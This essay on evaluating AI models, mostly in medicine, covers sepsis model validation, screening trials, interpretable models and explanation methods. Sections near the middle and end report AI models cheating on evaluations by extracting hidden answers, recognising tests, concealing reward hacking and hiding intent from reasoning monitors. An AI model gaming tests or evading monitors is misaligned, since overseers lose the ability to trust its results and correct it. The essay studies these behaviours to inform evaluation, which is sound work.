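A model can also do well on average but badly for some of the people it is used on. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to one group and 10% to another. If the model is right for 97% of the larger group and 77% of the smaller, its overall accuracy is 95%. An expert who is right 93% of the time for both groups has a lower average but is far better for the smaller group. Sampling error makes this hard to see, because a test of 1,000 patients will include only about 100 from the smaller group, giving their 77% a margin of error of about eight points either way. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported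 such a gap in chest X-ray models, which wrongly cleared ill patients more often when they were women, Black or Hispanic, or on low-income insurance.

A sepsis model used by hundreds of hospitals performed much worse at a new site than earlier results had suggested. The model came from Epic, whose electronic records system had 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024. Epic and a Colorado health system had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, they got 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

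At the threshold studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. Many of the correct alarms were of no use to doctors, because the patient had received antibiotics in good time anyway. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose treatment had been late.

Several of the problems already described may have contributed, including the label. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

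Timing can also keep a measured advantage from holding in use. *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, from 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study of 77,582 patients in which the model predicted sepsis reasonably well before the formal diagnosis but had trouble at earlier points. A sepsis score can rise because a doctor has already become suspicious and ordered tests. The score will then look accurate in the records, but it will have risen too late to help the doctor.

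How well a model works also depends on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, where warnings were most needed.

Michigan's result was fairly typical. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a later meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, found an average area under the curve of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that the studies mostly looked at its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients, had since undergone independent validation at four health systems. Even if the newer model is better, hospitals used the older one for years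 before anyone had pooled the evidence on its performance.

Other models perform better at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed, on 205,005 encounters at four community sites and found areas under the curve between 0.91 and 0.96. But sepsis was rare enough that, averaged over thresholds, only about a fifth to a quarter of its alarms would be right. A buyer could have learned how differently the two models would perform only by testing them locally, not by comparing their original scores.

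Accuracy figures make a model look more useful than it is when they leave out patients it could not assess. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reviews a glaucoma system that Australian general practitioners tried out. The system found 65% of cases and correctly cleared 94.6% of healthy patients, but these figures cover only the 277 people whose images it could analyse. The practices could not get a usable image for a substantial share of the patients who joined the study, and patients without one still have to see a clinician.

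A model that passes all these checks can still become less accurate after deployment because of drift, a change in cases or practice. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed who its patients were and how ill they looked. A less obvious change, such as a new scanner or a new way of recording blood pressure, might also make a model less accurate without anyone linking the change to the errors.

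A successful model can also cause its own drift. If doctors treat every patient a sepsis model flags, and the treatment works, the next year's records will show flagged patients doing well. A developer who retrains the model on those records without accounting for the treatment will repeat the asthma mistake, teaching the model that such patients are at low risk.

### Trials with real patients

The strongest evidence comes from prospective trials that assign patients at random, because they test the model with a health service's own equipment, patients and staff. The largest recent example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a model estimated each woman's risk, sent lower-risk images to one radiologist and higher-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The model never cleared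 a woman by itself, so MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. This solves much of the missing-label problem, because many of the cancers that everyone missed at screening eventually cause symptoms.

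| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI reduced these cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the interval, 18%, falls just inside it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, so the overall result is very good. But the announcement's subtitle, "Fewer missed cancer cases", claims more than the main result supports.

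The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours that patients benefited from having caught early. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping patients.

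Trials in which the model works without a clinician are rarer. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the closest recent one for screening, which took place in Spain. Among 31,301 women, a model declared low-risk mammograms normal with no radiologist looking at them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 64%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the strategy also called back about 15% more women for further tests, and it failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure. Every mammogram also went through the usual reading by two people, so the trial shows how the strategy would have performed without any woman's screening relying on the model alone. The results cover cancers found at screening, so they do not show how many cancers the model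 and the radiologists both missed.

Some earlier trials tested more autonomous systems. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the one that led American regulators to authorise a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician. In 900 patients at primary care offices, the system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. In another trial, an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. That benefit came from more patients getting screened, and it would exist even if a specialist read the images slightly better.

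Trial results also depend on who the model is compared with. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* discusses a 2024 randomised trial by Djinbachian and colleagues, in which AI alone judged bowel polyps no worse than doctors with AI support. The doctors' accuracy was modest, so matching them did not make the AI safe to rely on. Matching them might still be enough for a hospital whose only alternative is those doctors.

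Better answers do not always lead to better health either. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that a language-based tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. The primary care review also describes a model that flagged people who might have dementia but did not, by itself, lead to more diagnoses. With the model alone, 10.3% of patients were diagnosed, compared with 12.4% under usual care. When the researchers combined it with a patient questionnaire, the figure rose to 15.4%.

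### When one fault affects every case

All these trials measure average performance over a limited period, which can hide the risk of a sudden failure. Suppose a country makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Experts get 5% of them wrong and a model gets 4% wrong, so switching to the model prevents 10,000 errors a year. Then a software update changes how images reach the model, and its error rate jumps to 30%. At about 2,740 cases a day, that adds about 712 errors a day. After about 14 days, the fault has caused as many extra errors as the switch was expected to prevent in a year.

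If 1,000 experts had shared the same work and one of them had begun making mistakes 30% of the time while the others carried on as before, the country would have had about 250 extra errors over a full year, fewer than one a day.

The harm from a shared fault therefore depends on how quickly somebody notices it. If staff can check a random 1% of cases, about 27 a day, against the right answers, they will normally find about one error a day. After the fault they will find about eight, which should alert them within a day or two. But the right answer often arrives late. A screening programme may not learn about a missed cancer for two years, and a bank finds out about a bad loan only when the borrower stops paying. Staff then have to watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the share of patients the model flags, or have experts keep reading a sample of the images the model reads.

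Faults that affect fewer patients are harder to catch. If the error rate rises to 30% for only 2% of patients, perhaps those scanned on one make of machine, the model makes about 14 extra errors a day and its overall error rate rises from 4% to 4.5%. That is still better than the experts, so the hospital has no reason to look for a fault based on the average, and the daily check includes an affected patient only about every other day. Over a year the fault harms 5,200 people, all from that small group.

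Being able to inspect a model could help staff find a fault sooner. Someone who can follow the calculation may notice that a blood test now arrives in different units before enough patients have been harmed for the problem to show up in the error rate. With an opaque model, staff can still check that the incoming data look normal, which would catch this fault and many others. They would have more trouble finding a fault in how the model uses normal-looking data.

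A fault also spreads further when many institutions use the same model. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1%. If two hospitals use copies of one model that misses 10%, a patient whose cancer the first hospital misses will get the same wrong answer at the second, so together they will still miss 10%. A second opinion then adds nothing, even though the average accuracy is the same as with the two radiologists. Similarly, a loan applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects can normally try another, but this won't help if every bank uses the same scoring model. Different models may not help much either if their developers trained them on the same data.

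Human experts can share mistakes too. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies had learned the same false theory, so a woman who asked a second surgeon would often have heard the same advice. But a developer can correct every copy of a shared model overnight, whereas a profession may take decades to give up a bad operation. This makes detecting faults even more important, since a quick correction is useful only after somebody has found the fault.

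Independent checks are therefore worth having even when each one is less accurate than the model. Doboszewski and Elder similarly think astronomers should trust opaque models to produce images of black holes only where other methods can check the results independently, and that where this is possible, there is little need to make the models explainable. Astronomers can process the same telescope data in several ways and compare the pictures. A hospital that has replaced its radiologists with one model has given up its easiest way to compare independent readings of the same scan.

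### When a model can recognise the test

A test predicts later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Repeating the official test could not have exposed this.

AI models can learn this kind of deception without anyone deliberately programming it. Developers train many language models by rewarding high scores on tasks, which can also reward getting the score without doing the task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public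 model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
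| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But an evaluator who missed the cheating would have arrived at the highest figure, which is more than twenty times the lowest, though they would still have known that the tasks could not reliably measure so long a horizon.

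Cheating inflates test scores. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also behave more carefully during the test, which would make it look safer than it is. Researchers have found that leading language models can often detect evaluations, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

A network that only labels X-rays is much less likely to recognise a test and answer differently, though it can still rely on quirks of the test images. The problem is more serious for the general-purpose language models that doctors and patients increasingly consult. Adding test cases can make the estimate of their accuracy more precise without making it a better guide to their accuracy in use. One remedy is to check the answers a model gives about real patients, where there is no test to recognise, but this again means waiting until somebody knows the right answers.

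The other remedy is to look inside. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it may become more worried if later models appear to behave much better, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a conventional pre-release test could settle whether they had, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

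## How far an accurate model can be inspected

Large neural networks are hard to understand, even for an evaluator with deep access to them. A hospital or court can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing an interpretable model instead. The usual objection is that an interpretable model will make more errors. Leo Breiman, an influential statistician, wrote in 2001 that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and many developers still assume this.

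### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a model must be hard to inspect to be more accurate. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, which is records in rows and columns, such as each defendant's age and number of previous arrests. She reports that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms it tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the power engineers could read the simpler models, they could point out problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

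Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. The comparison suggests that courts gain no accuracy by paying for a secret model. But COMPAS is probably simple inside, so this is weak evidence about models that even their makers can't understand.

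The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default and then to explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models predicted equally well. Her own team won a prize with an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature and adds up one number from each curve.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because the simple models of his day were too simple. A linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can fit that curve, and a judge can still read the curve from a graph.

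Breiman's own 1984 method for building decision trees relied on rules of thumb for adding and removing questions, and did not search for the best tree overall. Newer algorithms look for the model that minimises

error rate + λ × size of the model,

where size might be the number of rules and λ is the price of an extra one. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it prevents at least one error per hundred training cases. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but Rudin's group found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. The search can still be costly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

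### Why a simple model is often available

Rudin's explanation for these results builds on another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin argues that if there are a great many good models, at least one is probably simple.

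*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which it can be proved mathematically that at least one accurate model is simple. Every possible model can be pictured as a point on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every point on the map is within a mile of a simple model, then any region of good models that contains a circle with a radius of a mile must also contain a simple model, because there is one within a mile of the circle's centre.

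The argument fails if the region of good models is tiny or if all the simple models are far from it. It also shows only that a good simple model exists, not how to find it. But *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that on tabular data, a single decision tree about five questions deep can often perform about as well as a large combination of trees.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why many models often perform about equally well. Outcomes such as rearrest are noisy, because people with identical records go on to do different things. If 60 of every 100 defendants with the same record are not rearrested, a model that uses only the record can be right about at most 60 of them on average. A complicated model can appear to do better by memorising the training cases, but it then does worse on new ones. Analysts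 therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a rough test in which developers try several very different algorithms on their own problem. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, a simple model may be able to match them.

The results in *XNNTab* (2025) fit this advice. Scores range from 0 to 1 and give each category equal weight, however rare it is. On one dataset every method scored between 0.65 and 0.72, and logistic regression got 0.70. On another, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.97 and logistic regression 0.36. A single decision tree got 0.93 there, though a tree that accurate may be too big for anyone to read. On a third dataset XGBoost scored 0.64, the single tree 0.45 and logistic regression 0.22, so choosing either of the familiar interpretable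 methods would have meant much worse predictions.

### Where opaque models keep an advantage

INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes a comparison of opaque and interpretable models on nearly 100 datasets. The two kinds were about equally accurate on roughly 70% of the datasets, which supports Rudin's "often", but the choice between them mattered on the other 30% or so. Even when accuracy differs, the difference can be small. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.917 for the opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one.

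Newer opaque models may be widening the gap. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a neural network for tabular data and reports that its strongest version leads a benchmark of 51 datasets and, on part of it, is more than 420 Elo points ahead of any model outside its family. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 420-point lead corresponds to winning about 92% of comparisons. But a model could win each of those by a tiny margin, so the rating doesn't show how many errors a hospital would avoid by using it.

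For images and language, nobody has found a points score or short rule list that is nearly as accurate as a large neural network. Rudin attributes this to the low noise in these problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complicated model has an exact pattern to find. On this account, medicine has both low-noise and high-noise problems. Whether a scan shows a tumour depends mostly on what is in the image, but whether a patient survives five years depends on many things that aren't in their records. An interpretable model is therefore more likely to match a neural network at predicting survival from records than at reading scans.

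Rudin's group has tried to make image models partly readable. One of its networks identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of earlier clay-coloured sparrows. The network reaches its answer by adding up these similarities, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. But a person can see only that the network rated two heads as similar, not how it computed the rating, so the display might look just as convincing if the rating depended on the lighting.

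*Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, imagines a readable model that detects 75% of impending cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. It argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. That is a good reason to fund better readable models, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose this year. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers would then know how much accuracy they gain by giving up readability, and developers would have to try interpretable methods.

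### Whether people understand the models they can read

In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both sides of the supposed trade-off on public-policy data in *It's Just Not That Simple*. One task used 1,044 records of Portuguese students to predict who would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The team assumed that the school and the assessors could each handle only a quarter of the cases, so they also measured precision among the top-ranked quarter, meaning the share of those cases that the model flagged correctly.

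| | Accuracy | Precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Students: best opaque model | 89% | 77% |
| Students: best interpretable model | 88% | 77% |
| Houses: best opaque model | 89% | 85% |
| Houses: best interpretable model | 88% | 78% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the models. But if assessors visited a quarter of the houses, or about 5,400, the opaque model's seven-point advantage in precision would mean about 380 more visits to the right houses.

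The team then asked 168 people working in education and 168 in property to use the models. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model, with a list of the features that most affected each model's answers. They had to predict each model's answer for a new case and name its most important feature. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree chose the question at the top as the most important, although the list showed that it wasn't.

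*No silver bullet* helps explain such mistakes. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether a patient is over 65, then checks everyone's blood pressure, and predicts danger whenever the pressure is low. Someone who follows an older patient's path through the tree will think that age and blood pressure both contributed, although age made no difference. In a large tree, many checks along a path may be irrelevant in this way. Even readable models therefore sometimes need a separate explanation, though a program can quickly find the checks that matter.

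Bell and colleagues measured how well people understood a model after about ten minutes, in a survey with nothing at stake, and some participants misunderstood the second task. The survey didn't test whether people can look for implausible rules, as an auditor might for a month. The asthma rule came to light because doctors could look for such rules.

### How a post hoc explanation works

If only an opaque model is accurate enough, developers can still add post hoc explanations. One popular method, SHAP, divides the credit for an answer among the model's input features. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing winnings fairly among a team's members.

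Suppose an opaque model estimates that a patient with a fast heart rate and low blood pressure has a 50% risk of dying, compared with 10% for a patient with neither. SHAP would account for the 40-point difference like this:

1. Run the model with neither finding, with each one alone and with both. In this example the risks are 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%. (In practice the software fills in the missing findings with values from other patients.)
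2. Add the findings one at a time. Adding the fast heart rate first raises the risk by 10 points, and adding the low blood pressure then raises it by another 30.
3. Add them in the opposite order. Now the blood pressure adds 10 points and the heart rate adds 30.
4. Average the results. Each finding gets credit for 20 points.

With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to run, so the software usually estimates the result.

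A different model could produce the same explanation:

| Findings | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Fast heart rate only | 20% | 30% |
| Low blood pressure only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| Credit to each finding | 20 points | 20 points |

The first model assigns extra risk to the combination, while the second only adds the two risks. A doctor who saw only the credits might assume that without the fast heart rate the patient's predicted risk would be 30%. That would be right for the second model, but the first would predict 20%.

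LIME's simple formulas leave out detail too, and so do saliency maps, which colour the areas of an image that most influenced the answer.

### What an approximation is worth

Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that post hoc explanations of a model give doctors only "ersatz understanding". They regard such explanations as rationalisations that leave people with the false impression that they understand the model. HealthExec, a trade publication, also reports the objection that explanations can be unstable, so that changing a few pixels in an image might produce a contradictory explanation.

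Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, one in ten explanations is wrong, and a doctor can't tell which.

An explanation can also predict a model's answers well while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race at all. (Its scores could still disadvantage Black defendants, but a defendant who wanted to challenge his score would need to know which features produced it.)

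Saliency maps are also limited because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of evidence that a picture shows a husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a 2018 study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks.

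In the same paper, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring nevertheless argue that the critics go too far. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either. In a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's answer would change when its inputs changed. Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can help doctors decide when to follow a model, although other studies have found no benefit or even harm.

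The dispute is partly about how closely the explanations approximate the opaque model, which can be measured. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares predictions made from the explanations alone with the model's own. The explanation-based predictions lost little accuracy on the datasets it covers. They will lose more for a model like the first one in the table above, where the effect of one finding depends heavily on another.

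Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that explanations can match a model less closely for some groups than for others, so a good average can hide poor explanations for some people. They want developers to tell users about these gaps. A hospital could reasonably refuse to rely on explanations until it has seen how closely they match the model for different groups of its own patients.

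It is still easier to check whether an explanation matches a model's answers than whether it matches the model's calculation. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. If several methods agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. Schuster and Boge therefore want each method tested first for whether it explains relevantly similar cases consistently. That would rule out unstable methods, but not methods that are consistently wrong.

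Even an explanation that describes a model perfectly might not describe the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish two judgements that people tend to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, and a model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Neither judgement establishes whether the model reaches its predictions by the same process that produces the outcomes. For example, a faithful explanation of an accurate pneumonia model could show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but that would not mean asthma protects people.

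Oh and Jin argue that more accurate models and more faithful explanations can't close this gap, and that researchers need outside evidence, such as an experiment. They accept that a model's reliability can justify believing its prediction. Their warning applies to people who want to learn about causes, including a doctor who slows a patient's heart because SHAP attributed 20 points of the patient's predicted risk to heart rate.

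### Looking inside large language models

SHAP and LIME change a model's inputs and measure how its outputs change. Researchers also study the numbers that a network computes between input and output. To make these numbers readable, they train a second network to re-express them as a larger set of features, each active only for a narrow range of inputs, such as mentions of Texas. They can then trace how some features activate others. To check the result, they switch a feature off and see whether the answer changes as expected.

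Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one test, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision. Before it answered, features for pre-eclampsia had become active, although the question didn't mention this dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis.

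This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the effect. But the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and working through even a short prompt could take hours. The second network also reproduces the first one imperfectly. Oh and Jin's distinction applies too, since a perfect account of how a model links symptoms to pre-eclampsia would not show that the link is medically sound.

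In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such methods can find a hidden fault. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. The training data helped a great deal, so access to the internals does not fully explain the three teams' success.

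### Whether written-out reasoning can be trusted

Reading what a language model writes before it answers is much easier than examining its internal computation, but the written account can be wrong even when the answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

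In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something important. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had presumably influenced the model, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone checking the reasoning would usually have missed the real reason for the answer.

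Written reasoning can still expose faults that would otherwise be hard to see. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for two known kinds of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, but only 60% when it could see only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often kept cheating without revealing the intention. Developers who want to use a model's reasoning as evidence therefore have to be careful about training the model to make that reasoning look good.

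Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models had far more trouble concealing what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. This suggests that written reasoning could become less informative as models improve, since they will need to write out the steps for fewer tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A hospital that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore check whether this still works whenever it installs a new version.

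### Which errors inspection has caught

| Kind of model | What people can inspect | Errors it has exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule list, points score or additive model | The whole calculation | The asthma rule; faulty data about New York's electrical grid |
| Opaque image model | Approximate accounts of what influenced an answer | Snow in the husky pictures; the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine |
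| Large language model, from its internals | Some of the steps, for some prompts | A fault that researchers had planted |
| Large language model, from its written reasoning | Text that may leave out the real reason | Cheating on programming tasks |

As with the asthma rule, people mostly recognised these errors because they already knew better. Inspection is therefore likely to work less well when a model relies on a pattern that nobody has reason to suspect.

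The examples also don't show how many errors inspection misses. Researchers can measure this by planting faults in a model and counting the ones inspectors find. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with image models in 2022, they found that post hoc explanations could reveal a shortcut the user already suspected, but were often ineffective when the user did not know what to look for.

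## What questioning a human expert reveals

Nobody, including the radiologist, can follow how a radiologist's brain turns an image into a diagnosis. According to the double standard argument, machines should therefore not have to be more transparent than the human experts we already accept. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) gave the argument its best-known form in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They criticized, among others, a House of Lords committee that had called an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unacceptable unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if these were less accurate.

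The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Experts' decisions come from processes that nobody can inspect, and the reasons experts give may not describe those processes.
2. We accept their decisions anyway, because ordinary reasons are good enough for practical purposes.
3. An opaque model can supply reasons of the same kind.
4. So its opacity does not justify demanding more from it than from an expert.

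Zerilli and colleagues explain "ordinary reasons" using an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We usually explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. For example, Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had spent too much that week and is saving for a home. A complete description of her brain cells would not help a friend understand why. A judge's reasons for a sentence are longer but of the same type. A car insurer's model could provide a similar explanation, such as that a driver would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

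The law also leaves much of a judge's thinking unexamined. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. A judge who has already settled on a fair result may search the precedents for something to support it. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review that found prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors, although nearly all of them try to be impartial.

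One possible objection is that a single model can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whoever decides. Another objection is that experts often work in groups, whose members have to justify themselves to each other. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people can be satisfied by very poor justifications. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, people who tried to jump a photocopier queue succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. But this helped only when they had a few pages to copy, not when they had twenty, so people may listen more critically when more is at stake.

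### Whether people know their own reasons

Much of the evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from psychology experiments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people work out what would plausibly have caused such a judgement, much as an onlooker would. Their answer is right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

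In one of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, volunteers who had taken painful electric shocks during a learning task agreed to go through it again. The experimenters told some of them that the research was very important, and gave others little reason beyond curiosity. The second group learned faster and reacted less physically to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks hurt less. But they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson found that most experiments of this type changed what people did without changing what they said about their feelings. They wrote to the researchers to ask how closely people's behavior matched their reports. Only three still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

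People can also be unaware that they have changed their minds. In a 1970 experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 people in a shop to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

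In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported a result they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to swap in the other one. People noticed at once in only about 13% of these trials, and detected about a quarter of the swaps when later reports were included. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

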